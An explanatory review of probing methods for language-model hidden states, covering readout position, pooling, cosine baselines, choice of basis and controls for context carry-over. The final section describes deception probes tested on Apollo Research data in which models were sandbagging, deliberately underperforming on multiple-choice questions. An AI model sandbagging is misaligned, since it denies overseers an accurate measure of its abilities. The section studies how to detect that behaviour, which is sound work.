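# Readout position, dimensionality and choice of basis in probing studies of language models

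## What a probing study measures, and the choices behind it

A probing study tests what information a neural network's internal states contain. The researcher runs text through a trained language model, records the vectors of numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small second model, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those vectors, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts well on text it was not trained on, the vectors carry information about the property. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Probes have since recovered syntax trees, world knowledge and the correct answers to questions that a model got wrong, according to the overview in *What do your logits know?* (2026).

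In Belinkov's notation, a probing score depends on the probe, the original model, the data used to train the model, and the data used to train the probe. Readers can easily forget the other three factors and treat the score as a fact about the model alone. The notation has a subscript for the layer that supplies the vectors but none for the token, even though a model computes a separate vector for every token.

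### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied open model, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this as x_{i+1} = x_i + c_i, where c_i is the contribution of layer i. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next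 token.

In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the attention weight from each position to later positions to zero, so the state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. In "The bank was steep and muddy", the state at "bank" contains no information from "steep", so it cannot determine whether the bank is a river's edge or a lender. The information needed to tell them apart is available at "muddy", where the model can attend to every earlier word.

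A token's state can carry information from earlier tokens, but nothing guarantees that it does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attention head in the third layer can read what earlier tokens hold only at that same depth, not in later layers. Still, context contributes a great deal. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the states of words such as "walk" in six models and attributed 56 to 72 per cent of the variation to the particular context and 19 to 38 per cent to the identity of the word.

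### How to make a probe

A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each dimension of the hidden state h, and a constant b. Its score is w·h + b, the weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus the constant. Training adjusts the weights until examples with the property score high and examples without it score low. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one could itself compute the property from other information in the state.

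The difference-of-means vector requires no training. It is the mean hidden state of one class minus the mean hidden state of a comparison set: Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. It can serve as a probe, with Δμ in place of w. It is also commonly used for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its hidden states as it runs.

The difference of means and the best linear probe can point in quite different directions. Suppose states have two dimensions, the class means differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The difference of means weights both axes equally, so noise from the first axis dominates its scores. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.01, 1) and puts almost no weight on the noisy axis. If each class is normally distributed, the difference of means ranks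 a random positive example above a random negative one with probability 0.56, and the best linear probe does so with probability 0.76. This probability is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

The gap is large in real models too. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a graded series of directions, from variance-adjusted to the plain difference of means, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The order reversed when they used the same directions for steering. With the disturbance to unrelated text held equal, the best direction for detecting truthfulness shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to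 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did.

A direction that predicts a property well may have little to do with how the model produces its answers. A good probe shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a linear formula can recover it from the state. Whether the model uses that information is a causal question that requires an intervention, such as steering along the direction or deleting it. Decodability is also weaker than it sounds because a probe with many weights can fit meaningless labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they train the same probe on arbitrary labels.

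### One text on its way to a score

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiment is a good example of how many choices a probing study involves. Each of their examples is a question followed by one candidate answer, and is labelled "true" or "false". An invented true example is "Q: What is the capital of Australia? A: Canberra", and its false counterpart ends in "Sydney".

The researcher has to choose which layer to probe. For truthfulness in Llama, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.886 at layer 4, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. From three eighths of the model's depth onwards, AUROC varied by no more than 0.04 for any combination of model and concept, so the choice among those layers made little difference. It could matter more for other properties. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer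 wrote, so some of what a probe detects at one layer may be gone at the next.

The next choice is the readout position, the token whose state goes to the probe. Sadeghi and Becker used the last token, which in the example belongs to "Canberra". If the text had ended in a full stop, the probe would have received the full stop's state instead.

The alternative is pooling, which combines the states of several tokens. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that under a causal mask only the last token has access to the whole input, so an average mixes its state with those of tokens that had access only to the beginning. The argument for pooling is that a property such as tone is spread over a whole passage, and the final token may hold little of it. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, averaging the states lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016 and raised it for sentiment by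 0.006 to 0.015, though the gains for sentiment were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score did worse throughout, by up to 0.10. That result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because they fitted the direction only on last tokens and then applied it to all the others.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules over 17 concepts in three models, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Many of the concepts were easy under almost any rule, but on six of medium difficulty the best rule led by 0.042 to 0.113. EleutherAI, a research group, trained probes on two small Gemma models and found that averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

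"Mean pooling" can refer to two procedures. Some studies average the hidden states and score the average, while others, such as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), score every token and average the scores. A fixed linear probe gives the same number either way, because the average of w·h over the tokens equals w·(average h). But a probe trained on averaged states will generally have different weights from one trained token by token.

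Centring subtracts the average state from every state. This has little effect on a linear probe, because its constant b absorbs the shift, but it can drastically change the angles between states. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, but once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted, they point in opposite directions. Scaling matters because the raw values differ widely in size between models and between dimensions. The average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Within a single model, a few "rogue" dimensions have far larger means and variances than the rest, and Houghton and colleagues divided every dimension by its standard deviation to keep these from dominating the others.

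The researcher must also choose a score, a threshold and the axes. The score may be accuracy, AUROC, or an angle between two directions. The threshold determines what counts as a finding, so it matters whether the researcher sets it before or after seeing the results. Sadeghi and Becker required in advance that an intermediate direction steer at least 10 per cent better than the difference of means. For truthfulness the largest gain was 9.6 per cent, and they reported a failure. If they had set the threshold afterwards, they might well have chosen 9 per cent, and the same result would have counted as a success.

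Many pipelines replace the model's own coordinates before applying the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, computes 16 numbers from the 2,048 in each hidden state and gives those to the probe. It fits this reduction on the training examples only. It also repeats the analysis with 4 to 64 numbers, which is a sensible way to check whether the result depends on how many are used.

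### Cosine similarity and the cosines of unrelated directions

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths.

If two unrelated directions are modelled as unit vectors u and v drawn independently at random, with every direction in d dimensions equally likely, their cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Rotating the coordinate system so that u lies along the first axis changes no angles and makes the cosine equal to v₁, the first coordinate of v. Positive and negative values of v₁ are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The variance of the cosine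 is therefore 1/d, which gives the standard deviation of 1/√d.

At d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.0156. A cosine of 0.1, which anyone used to ordinary correlations would dismiss, then lies more than six standard deviations from zero. In a smaller space of 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, and about 99.7 per cent of random pairs fall within 0.108 of zero, by the calculation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). (Someone who searches through ten thousand pairs will of course still find about thirty outside that band.)

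Real vectors do not fill their space evenly, however. Patrawala and colleagues compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in Llama on different, unrelated tokens. The mean cosine was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 0.033, twice the theoretical figure, because 500 to 800 directions out of 4,096 account for 80 per cent of the variance in a layer's contribution. Evenly scattered vectors would show the same spread in about 940 dimensions. By that standard, a cosine of −0.1 is about three standard deviations from zero, rather than the six given by the textbook formula. Hidden states are also often anisotropic, meaning that they tend to share a common direction, as (10, 1) and (10, −1) do. This raises the cosine between unrelated items well above zero.

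### Bases, rotations and whitening

A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector as coordinates. The same point has coordinates (3, 4) on the usual two axes and (3.5, −0.5) on the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), since 3.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (3, 4). The remaining definitions use four more points, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are the corners of a diamond whose long diagonal runs at 45 degrees.

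A rotation is a change of basis that preserves all lengths and angles; here the term includes reflections. Rotating the diamond by 45 degrees puts its long diagonal along an axis without changing its shape. The corner (2, 2) becomes (2.83, 0), so one of its coordinates is now zero, when neither was before.

Principal components are the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most, ordered from most variance to least. For the diamond, the first runs along (1, 1), with a variance of 4, and the second along (1, −1), with a variance of 1. Keeping only the first component would reduce each point to a single number, its position along the long diagonal.

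Whitening rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes it as multiplication by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. For the diamond, this means halving each point's coordinate along the long diagonal, which produces a square. Whitening also changes angles, which matters when researchers whiten before measuring angles between concept vectors. In this example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular before whitening and have a cosine of −0.6 after it.

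The effect of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation depends on the axes. Both coordinates of the diamond have a variance of 2.5 on the original axes, so the division shrinks the diamond without changing its shape. The same division on the principal axes turns the diamond into a square.

A Procrustes fit compares two sets of points matched in pairs. It finds the rotation, sometimes with one uniform rescaling, that brings the first set as close as possible to the second, measured by the sum of squared distances. With rescaling, the diamond fits perfectly onto a copy of itself turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size. The best fit of the diamond to the whitened square, even with rescaling, leaves a squared error equal to 10 per cent of the square's total squared length.

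| Quantity | After a rotation | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between states | same | changed |
| Cosines between centred states | same | changed |
| Whether a linear probe can separate two classes | same | same |
| Values on single coordinates | changed | changed |
| Sparsity (how many coordinates are near zero) | changed | changed |

Changing the basis doesn't affect linear decodability, because the probe can change along with the states. If R is a rotation, then w·h = (Rw)·(Rh), so the rotated probe gives every state the same score as before. A similar adjustment works for any invertible map. But if training penalises large weights, a probe trained on whitened states may give different scores, because whitening changes how large the weights must be to produce the same scores.

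The model can compensate for a change of basis in the same way. Cain inserted invertible maps into small image classifiers and put the inverse into the next layer's weights, which kept the predictions the same. A map that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others gave 37 per cent of the hidden states a new nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. A pure rotation left the cosines unchanged. Cain tested only small networks and a single hidden layer, and allows that the normalisation steps and running sums of a transformer may make some coordinate systems more natural than others. The rogue dimensions also suggest that the original axes of a trained language model are not interchangeable. But a claim about a particular axis, such as "dimension 1,512", needs evidence that this axis is special, which a claim about distances does not.

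Each case below involves one of three problems. First, a hidden state can hold information from any of the text before its token, so a probe may succeed by using that context and reveal nothing about the word or answer at the readout position. Second, in thousands of dimensions, data without structure can produce a score that suggests structure, so the score means little until someone has calculated its chance level for the same dimension, sample size and processing. Third, a researcher who chooses the basis after seeing the data can often find axes on which a prediction holds.

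## How much of a word's hidden state comes from the text before it

Houghton and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in the hidden states of words such as "walk" to the particular context. They also asked what the rest consists of, and in particular whether a model holds any information about "walk" as a verb beyond what it holds about "walk" in general and about verbs in general.

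### Word, class and interaction

They took sentences from six English treebanks, which are collections of text in which annotators have marked the grammar of every word. They selected 78 words, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occur at least ten times each as a subject and as an object. They treated "walk" and "walking" as separate words because otherwise the two classes would contain different tokens and could be distinguished by their input vectors alone.

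They ran the sentences through six models. Three were Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The other three, called OPT-BabyLM, have similar sizes but far less training: 20 passes through a small corpus of the kind of language available to children, about 3 billion tokens in all compared with Pythia's 300 billion. At every layer they recorded the hidden state at the word's last token and averaged it over all occurrences of word i in class c. They then split this average, M[i,c], into four parts:

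M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the mean over all words and classes. The item effect α(i) is the word's own mean minus μ, and the class effect β(c) is the class's mean minus μ. The interaction γ(i,c) is whatever remains. All four are vectors, but the arithmetic is the same in every dimension, so one dimension with invented values is enough to follow it:

| | Noun | Verb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
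| walk | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| run | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 11 | 9 | 10 |

The overall mean μ is 10. "Walk" averages 13, so α(walk) = 3 and α(run) = −3. Nouns average 11, so β(noun) = 1 and β(verb) = −1. If these effects simply added up, "walk" as a noun would have the value 10 + 3 + 1 = 14. The actual value is 15, so γ(walk, noun) = 1. The same subtraction gives −1 for "walk" as a verb, −1 for "run" as a noun and 1 for "run" as a verb. Nouns are 2 higher than verbs on average, but the gap is 4 for "walk" and 0 for "run". γ measures these departures from the average gap.

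To measure the size of each component, Houghton and colleagues add up its squared lengths and divide by the total for all three components. In the example, the squares over the four cells sum to 36 for the item effect, 4 for the class effect and 4 for the interaction, giving shares of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. The real shares are similar. At the deepest layer, the interaction's share was 0.10 to 0.24 for nouns and verbs and 0.05 to 0.09 for subjects and objects. At layer 0, before any attention, it was below 0.01 everywhere. These shares leave out the variation between individual contexts. When that is included, the interaction accounts for 2 to 8 per cent of the total variation in a token's state and the class effect for 1 to 3 per cent.

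### How two halves of the data cancel the noise

A typical word occurs only 15 to 19 times in each class, so its average state still depends on which contexts were sampled. This is a particular problem for γ, because it is a remainder and includes any error left by the other terms. Even if γ were zero for every word, its estimates would differ slightly from zero, and the sum of their squares would be positive.

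Houghton and colleagues therefore divide the occurrences of each word in each class into two random halves and compute the decomposition separately in each. If the two estimates are γ + e₁ and γ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors due to the contexts, their dot product is

(γ + e₁)·(γ + e₂) = ‖γ‖² + γ·e₂ + e₁·γ + e₁·e₂

The errors average zero, and they are independent because the halves share no occurrences. The last three terms therefore average zero, leaving the true squared length of γ. Squaring the length of a single estimate would instead give ‖γ‖² + ‖e₁‖² on average, and the second term grows with the variation between contexts.

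The method worked well on simulated states with a known interaction. The median estimate of a true share of 0.10 was 0.1001 when the variance between contexts was 50 times the variance between words and classes. When the simulation contained no interaction, the method detected one in about 6 per cent of runs, close to the intended 5 per cent.

However, splitting the data removes only random differences between contexts. If "walk" as a noun usually follows "a long" and "walk" as a verb usually follows "to", this difference in context will appear in both halves and remain in γ.

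### Does the interaction come from the preceding word's state?

The token "walk" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb, so in a causal model the difference between its hidden states in the two uses must come from the preceding text, apart from minor factors such as capitalization. This applies to both β and γ. It is unclear how the context produces the difference. The model may have combined the context with the word to determine how "walk" is being used, or the state at "walk" may simply retain some information from the preceding state, which it would have retained whatever the word was.

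If all nouns followed the same kinds of words, this leftover context would be the same for every noun and would be included in β. But "walk" may often follow "a long", while "run" may often follow "a trial". The leftover context then differs by word as well as by class, which produces an interaction even if the model doesn't process either word in a special way.

To test this, Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map from each token's state to the next:

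h_t ≈ W h_{t−1}

Here h_t is the state at the current token, h_{t−1} is the state at the preceding one, and W is a matrix. Each layer has its own W, fitted only on pairs in which the second token was not one of the words under study. The output of W therefore contains what carries over from the preceding state regardless of which word follows.

They then took the states just before each occurrence of "walk", "run" and the other words, passed them through W, and applied the same decomposition to the results. This gave a predicted interaction, γ̂, based on context alone. They compared it with the real one by the squared cosine:

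context share = (γ̂·γ)² / (‖γ̂‖² ‖γ‖²)

All the products use different halves of the data, for the reason given above. A cosine of 0.4 gives a share of 0.16. The measure ignores the overall size of γ̂, so W doesn't need to predict how strong the carry-over is, only its pattern. At the deepest layer the context shares were small:

| Model | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 125M | 0.15 | 0.15 |
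| OPT-BabyLM 350M | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Comparing each word's interaction with the prediction for a different word gave a share of 0.000, so the values in the table are not a by-product of the calculation.

In the OPT-BabyLM models, the context share reached 0.44 a quarter of the way through the layers (layer 3 of 12 or layer 6 of 24) and then fell. Measuring the interaction only at that layer, without this control, could overstate the part that depends on the word by almost a factor of two. In Pythia, the context share was small at every layer. The two families differ in architecture, tokenizer and amount of training, so this comparison can't show why their context shares differ.

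Because a linear map might be too simple to capture the carry-over, Houghton and colleagues replaced W with a small neural network, starting from the linear solution and training on the same pairs. The network predicted unseen word states with 5 to 25 per cent less error, but changed the context share by no more than 0.03 at any layer. They also applied the decomposition directly to the preceding states. The interaction there was smaller relative to the whole state than it was at the word, and it stayed flat across layers while the interaction at the word grew.

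### What a carry-over map cannot exclude

These checks make it unlikely that the interaction is mostly a copy of the preceding state. But the map uses only one earlier state, while attention gives the model access to all of them. In "the dog that she takes for a walk", an attention head at "walk" can use information from "dog" or "takes" directly. The state at "a" may not contain that information, and if it doesn't, no map from that state can recover it. The neural network has the same limitation because it receives the same input.

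How much an attention head draws on each earlier token also depends on the state at "walk". If "run" replaced "walk" in the same sentence, the head might attend to different words. The control counts such effects as "word-built", although the information comes from the context and the word only helps to select it. Houghton and colleagues describe most of the interaction as "unique to the lexical representation itself", which is a stronger claim than the control supports. In their appendix, they conclude more carefully that a linear prediction from the preceding context cannot explain the interaction. A more direct test would put "run" into the contexts where "walk" occurred and check how much of the interaction for "walk" remained.

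After the shared class direction β was removed, a probe on the largest Pythia model distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94 per cent accuracy, and its subject uses from its object uses with 84 per cent. With shuffled labels, the same probe scored about 50 per cent. The shuffled-label control doesn't show that the information depends on the word, because a model can already predict a noun after "a long". Training the same probe on the preceding hidden state would show how much of the 94 per cent accuracy is possible before the model reads the word.

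Their experiment with an artificial language provides better evidence that an interaction can arise without help from context. They trained small networks on a language with 60 words, 4 classes and contexts drawn at random, so no word or class had typical contexts. In some versions, the word and class effects were additive. Networks with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, still developed an interaction in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected from false alarms. The ReLU can create an interaction from additive effects. If a word and a class each contribute either 1 or −1, the four sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0, 0 and 0, which no longer split into a word effect plus a class effect. The interaction's median share was only 0.006 in the widest networks, far below the values in language models. Still, some interaction may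 come from the network's arithmetic and reflect nothing particular about English.

Carry-over is also a problem for an earlier study of phrases, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026). They trained a probe to distinguish the preposition "up" from other tokens and applied it to "up" in phrases such as "pick up". The hidden state of "up" resembled the ordinary preposition less when the phrase was more frequent and when "up" was more predictable after the verb. In OLMo-3 7B, the probe's score averaged 8.25 and fell by 2.72 for each standard deviation increase in predictability. They took this as evidence that models store common phrases as wholes.

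They argue that if a preceding verb alone caused the change, all such phrases would show it equally. This would follow only if all verbs affected the next hidden state in the same way, and a verb that strongly predicts "up" may well affect it differently from one that does not. A carry-over map from the state at the verb would be a natural way to separate the two explanations.

### Finding the rejected path by elimination

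Some studies use a readout position where the token has no relevant content, so any information about the question must come from earlier text. Sion (2026, *Before the Choice*) studied whether a model that chooses one of two paths through a maze also represents the path it rejects. The prompt describes the maze in words, including which state follows which and the reward at the end of each path. The model, Gemma 4 31B, answers A or B. The readout position is the last token before the answer, which is a formatting marker.

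The first target was the end of the rejected path. But in all 300 pilot mazes, this state had the smallest reward in the prompt, so anyone could find it without following a path. Sion replaced it with u₂, the second state on the rejected path. The corresponding state on the chosen path is c₂.

The probe combined the hidden state at the readout position with a vector for each candidate label, called a key, and picked the label with the highest score. In a test with criteria fixed in advance, the keys came from the model's input vectors, which contain nothing about the maze. The probe named u₂ correctly in both versions of a maze for 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8 per cent expected from guessing among six labels. A baseline using seven features of the text and the model's choice was correct for 19.5 per cent. Sion then found that the probe couldn't even identify labels that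 the prompt linked explicitly to the chosen action, so its failure was weak evidence about what the model represents.

In the next version, Sion took the keys from hidden states at the places where the prompt mentions each label. The results improved greatly, with the probe identifying the first state on the chosen path about 96 per cent of the time and u₂ in both versions of a maze about 69 per cent of the time. But these keys also depend on the text before them, so they may already contain the label's place in the maze. Sion therefore tested a control that used only the chosen letter and the keys. In some settings it identified the first state on the chosen path with an accuracy of 1.00, so the hidden state at the readout position was unnecessary for that target.

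Such controls did less well on u₂ itself, with at most 57 per cent of pairs correct, so the readout state seemed to add information. That information was not necessarily about the rejected path, however, because each maze has only two states at the second step, one on each path. If they are K and M and the chosen path runs through K, then u₂ must be M. Sion built a decoder that predicted c₂ and then output the other state. It was correct in 81.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 68.8 per cent for the probe trained directly on u₂. A larger sample would not have shown whether the readout state carried separate information about the rejected path, because identifying c₂ in this maze also identifies u₂.

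Sion then redesigned the mazes so that the rejected branch splits into two routes of equal length, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end. In each pair of mazes, these two routes swap roles, while the chosen path, the model's choice and the list of labels stay the same. In one ordering of the rules, the lines that differ come after the mentions that supply the two keys. Under a causal mask, later text cannot affect these keys, and Sion confirmed that they were bit-for-bit identical in 1,000 pairs. A decoder that has only the choice and the keys must therefore give the same answer for both mazes in a pair, and is right for exactly one of them. Its accuracy is 0.5, so a reliably higher score would require the readout state.

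The probe's accuracy on the rejected path was 0.521 (95 per cent interval 0.480 to 0.557). The same method identified the first state on the chosen path among 12 labels with an accuracy of 0.886, and the continuation of the chosen path with an accuracy of 0.756, so it could find some information of this kind. An earlier round with less training data also gave a result near 0.5 for the rejected path, but the probe failed its test on the chosen path in that round, so Sion rightly called it inconclusive.

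When the lines that differ came before the keys, accuracy rose to 0.703. Decoders without the individual readout state reached at most 0.517 on these pairs, so the probe needed the readout state as well as the keys. Sion made this comparison after seeing the data. A different probe might have found information about the rejected path, so the result near 0.5 doesn't prove that the model ignores it. Sion estimated that a new test on 600 groups of mazes would have about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an advantage as small as 0.02, and did not run it.

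The paired design also made the chance level easy to get wrong. Sion had first planned to count a pair as correct when both answers were right, with chance at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But a decoder may tend to give the two mazes opposite answers without any information about which is which. Since the correct answers are also opposite, it gets both right on half the pairs. In simulations of such decoders, the planned rule produced a false discovery every time. Sion switched to accuracy per maze, for which chance is 0.5 whether or not the decoder tends to give opposite answers.

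### What a name gives away without context

The opposite control keeps the word and removes the context. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of 300 numbers, based on the words it appears near in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". For a name or a sentence, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words.

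The main comparison concerned a result by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the hidden states of Llama 2 models. They gave the models each name and read the hidden state at its last token. Barenholtz repeated this with their data and the same kind of linear probe. The scores below are R², the share of variance the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores about 0.

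| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe static vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec static vectors | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 7B, input vector of the last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B, average of all input vectors | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 2.8B, best layer on validation data | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, best layer on validation data | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
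| The true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

More than half of Llama's score is available from the words in the name, and the rest comes from the model's processing. The transformers also received only the name, so the only preceding context was the earlier part of the name. With Pythia's tokenizer, 97 per cent of names take up more than one token. Combining the name's tokens does not by itself explain the gain, because averaging all the input vectors only brings Llama to about the level of the static vectors.

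A high score requires little knowledge of geography. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude (last row of the table). Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Llama has some finer information, but most of its lead comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

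Part of that lead may come from working out who or what a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate people or places with the same name. On names that have such a vector, the article vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.77, 0.81 and 0.74 for Pythia and 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama. Their R² on places matches Pythia's, but their typical error was 2,448 kilometres, about twice Pythia's 1,192. They also have an advantage because they are given the correct identity, which the transformers must infer from the name, and because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the test data.

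Barenholtz also fitted a linear map from the static vectors to the hidden states, the reverse of the carry-over map. Subtracting the predicted part removed at most a third of the variance in Llama's states, but lowered R² for the coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference. So the probe relies largely on the part of the state that static vectors can predict.

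Barenholtz concludes that a probe's success on a random selection of unseen names cannot distinguish a map of the world from a collection of word associations. This doesn't show that Llama lacks a map. A defender of the original claim could reply that static vectors also contain a rough map, since the way people write about places reflects where they are. In a harder test, which left out a whole continent during training, all the methods predicted its coordinates worse than always guessing their average would have. With whole periods left out, Llama and Pythia kept a little accuracy on death years, with an R² of 0.19 and 0.11, while the R² for static vectors fell below zero.

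The same baseline can be applied to sentences, where it removes more context. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported that a difference-of-means vector separates descriptions of pain from control sentences in 25 language models, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Averages of static vectors, which ignore word order, reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. They also did well on emotions in stories that avoid naming them. However, they separated pain only weakly from intense positive experiences, at 0.66 to 0.71, while the direction in the language models separated the two in every model. The word-only baseline therefore accounts for much of the separation between pain and control sentences, but not of that between pain and intense positive experiences.

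### Comparing both controls with the full state

Testing the context and the word separately can still miss how a model combines them. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's steering, and the reverse is true of "predictable". In the four sentences "The plot was unpredictable", "The plot was predictable", "The steering was unpredictable" and "The steering was predictable", a reader needs both the subject and the last word to tell whether the remark is positive.

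A linear probe that receives both inputs side by side cannot solve this either, because its score is a number for the context plus a number for the word. The two positive sentences together contain each subject and each adjective once, and so do the two negative ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the probe cannot put both positive sentences above the threshold and both negative ones below it. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last word can succeed only if the model has already combined the context and the word. In the decomposition by Houghton and colleagues, this combination would be part of γ.

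| Input to a linear probe | What it can use |
|---|---|
| The preceding state | Context, whatever word follows |
| The word's static vector | The word, whatever came before |
| Both side by side | The sum of their separate contributions |
| The hidden state at the word | Also anything the model computed by combining them |

The gain from the third row to the fourth, both with a linear probe, is the best evidence in this comparison that the model has processed the word in its context. But the preceding state may lack information from further back, which would inflate the gain. Adding the states of several earlier tokens reduces this problem but gives the probe more weights to fit.

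## Last token or average: probes for deception and evaluation awareness

In September 2026 a researcher reported on an online forum that one change to a set of responses raised a deception probe's score under one pooling rule and lowered it under another. The data came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researcher trained the probe on free role-playing dialogue in which a model spoke as a character, honestly in some examples and deceptively in others. The test set consisted of answers to multiple-choice questions, and in some of them the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

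In an earlier round with five models, the probe had ranked the sandbagging answers below the honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.157 to 0.273, well below the chance level of 0.5. Reversing the probe's sign would have given 0.727 to 0.843. The researcher suspected that the response format was responsible, because the probe received the average state over the whole response, and the multiple-choice responses had tags and a set layout that the dialogues lacked.

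### The fixed-template test

To test this, the researcher replaced each multiple-choice response with the words "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer the response had chosen. Each response kept its honest or deceptive label. One probe used the average over the whole response, and another used the average over its last four tokens.

The researcher explored the design on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, chose the four-token window from the Llama results, and then froze the procedure. The main measure was the change in AUROC due to the template under whole-response pooling, minus the same change under four-token pooling. The final test used Llama 3.2 3B, which had been in the earlier round but had played no part in designing the follow-up. On 912 responses, the AUROC was:

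| Pooling | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found that the code had split some training responses wrongly, and after the correction the difference was 0.395.

In the first row, the template moved the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428, closer to the chance level of 0.5, so it mostly removed a separation that had the wrong sign and did not improve detection. With the last four tokens, it turned a weak separation in the right direction into a weak one in the wrong direction. None of the four scores is good enough for a usable detector.

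The comparison also changes both the probe's weights and the tokens it scores, because each pooling rule had its own probe, trained on role-playing states pooled in the same way. Applying each probe to both kinds of pooled state would separate the two effects. If the template also lowered the whole-response probe's AUROC when it scored only the last four tokens, the difference would come from the tokens, but if the template still raised it, the difference would come from the weights.

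Besides changing the format, the template deletes the reasoning that justified the label, and a sentence such as "my answer is B" is not deceptive in itself. The probe could still use the topic, because the state at the last tokens can carry information from the question. Classifying answers only by which collection the question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946, since nearly all the deceptive answers are to questions about hazardous knowledge and nearly all the honest ones are to general questions. The researcher found the same pattern within each collection, but one had only 21 deceptive answers and the other only 29 honest ones.

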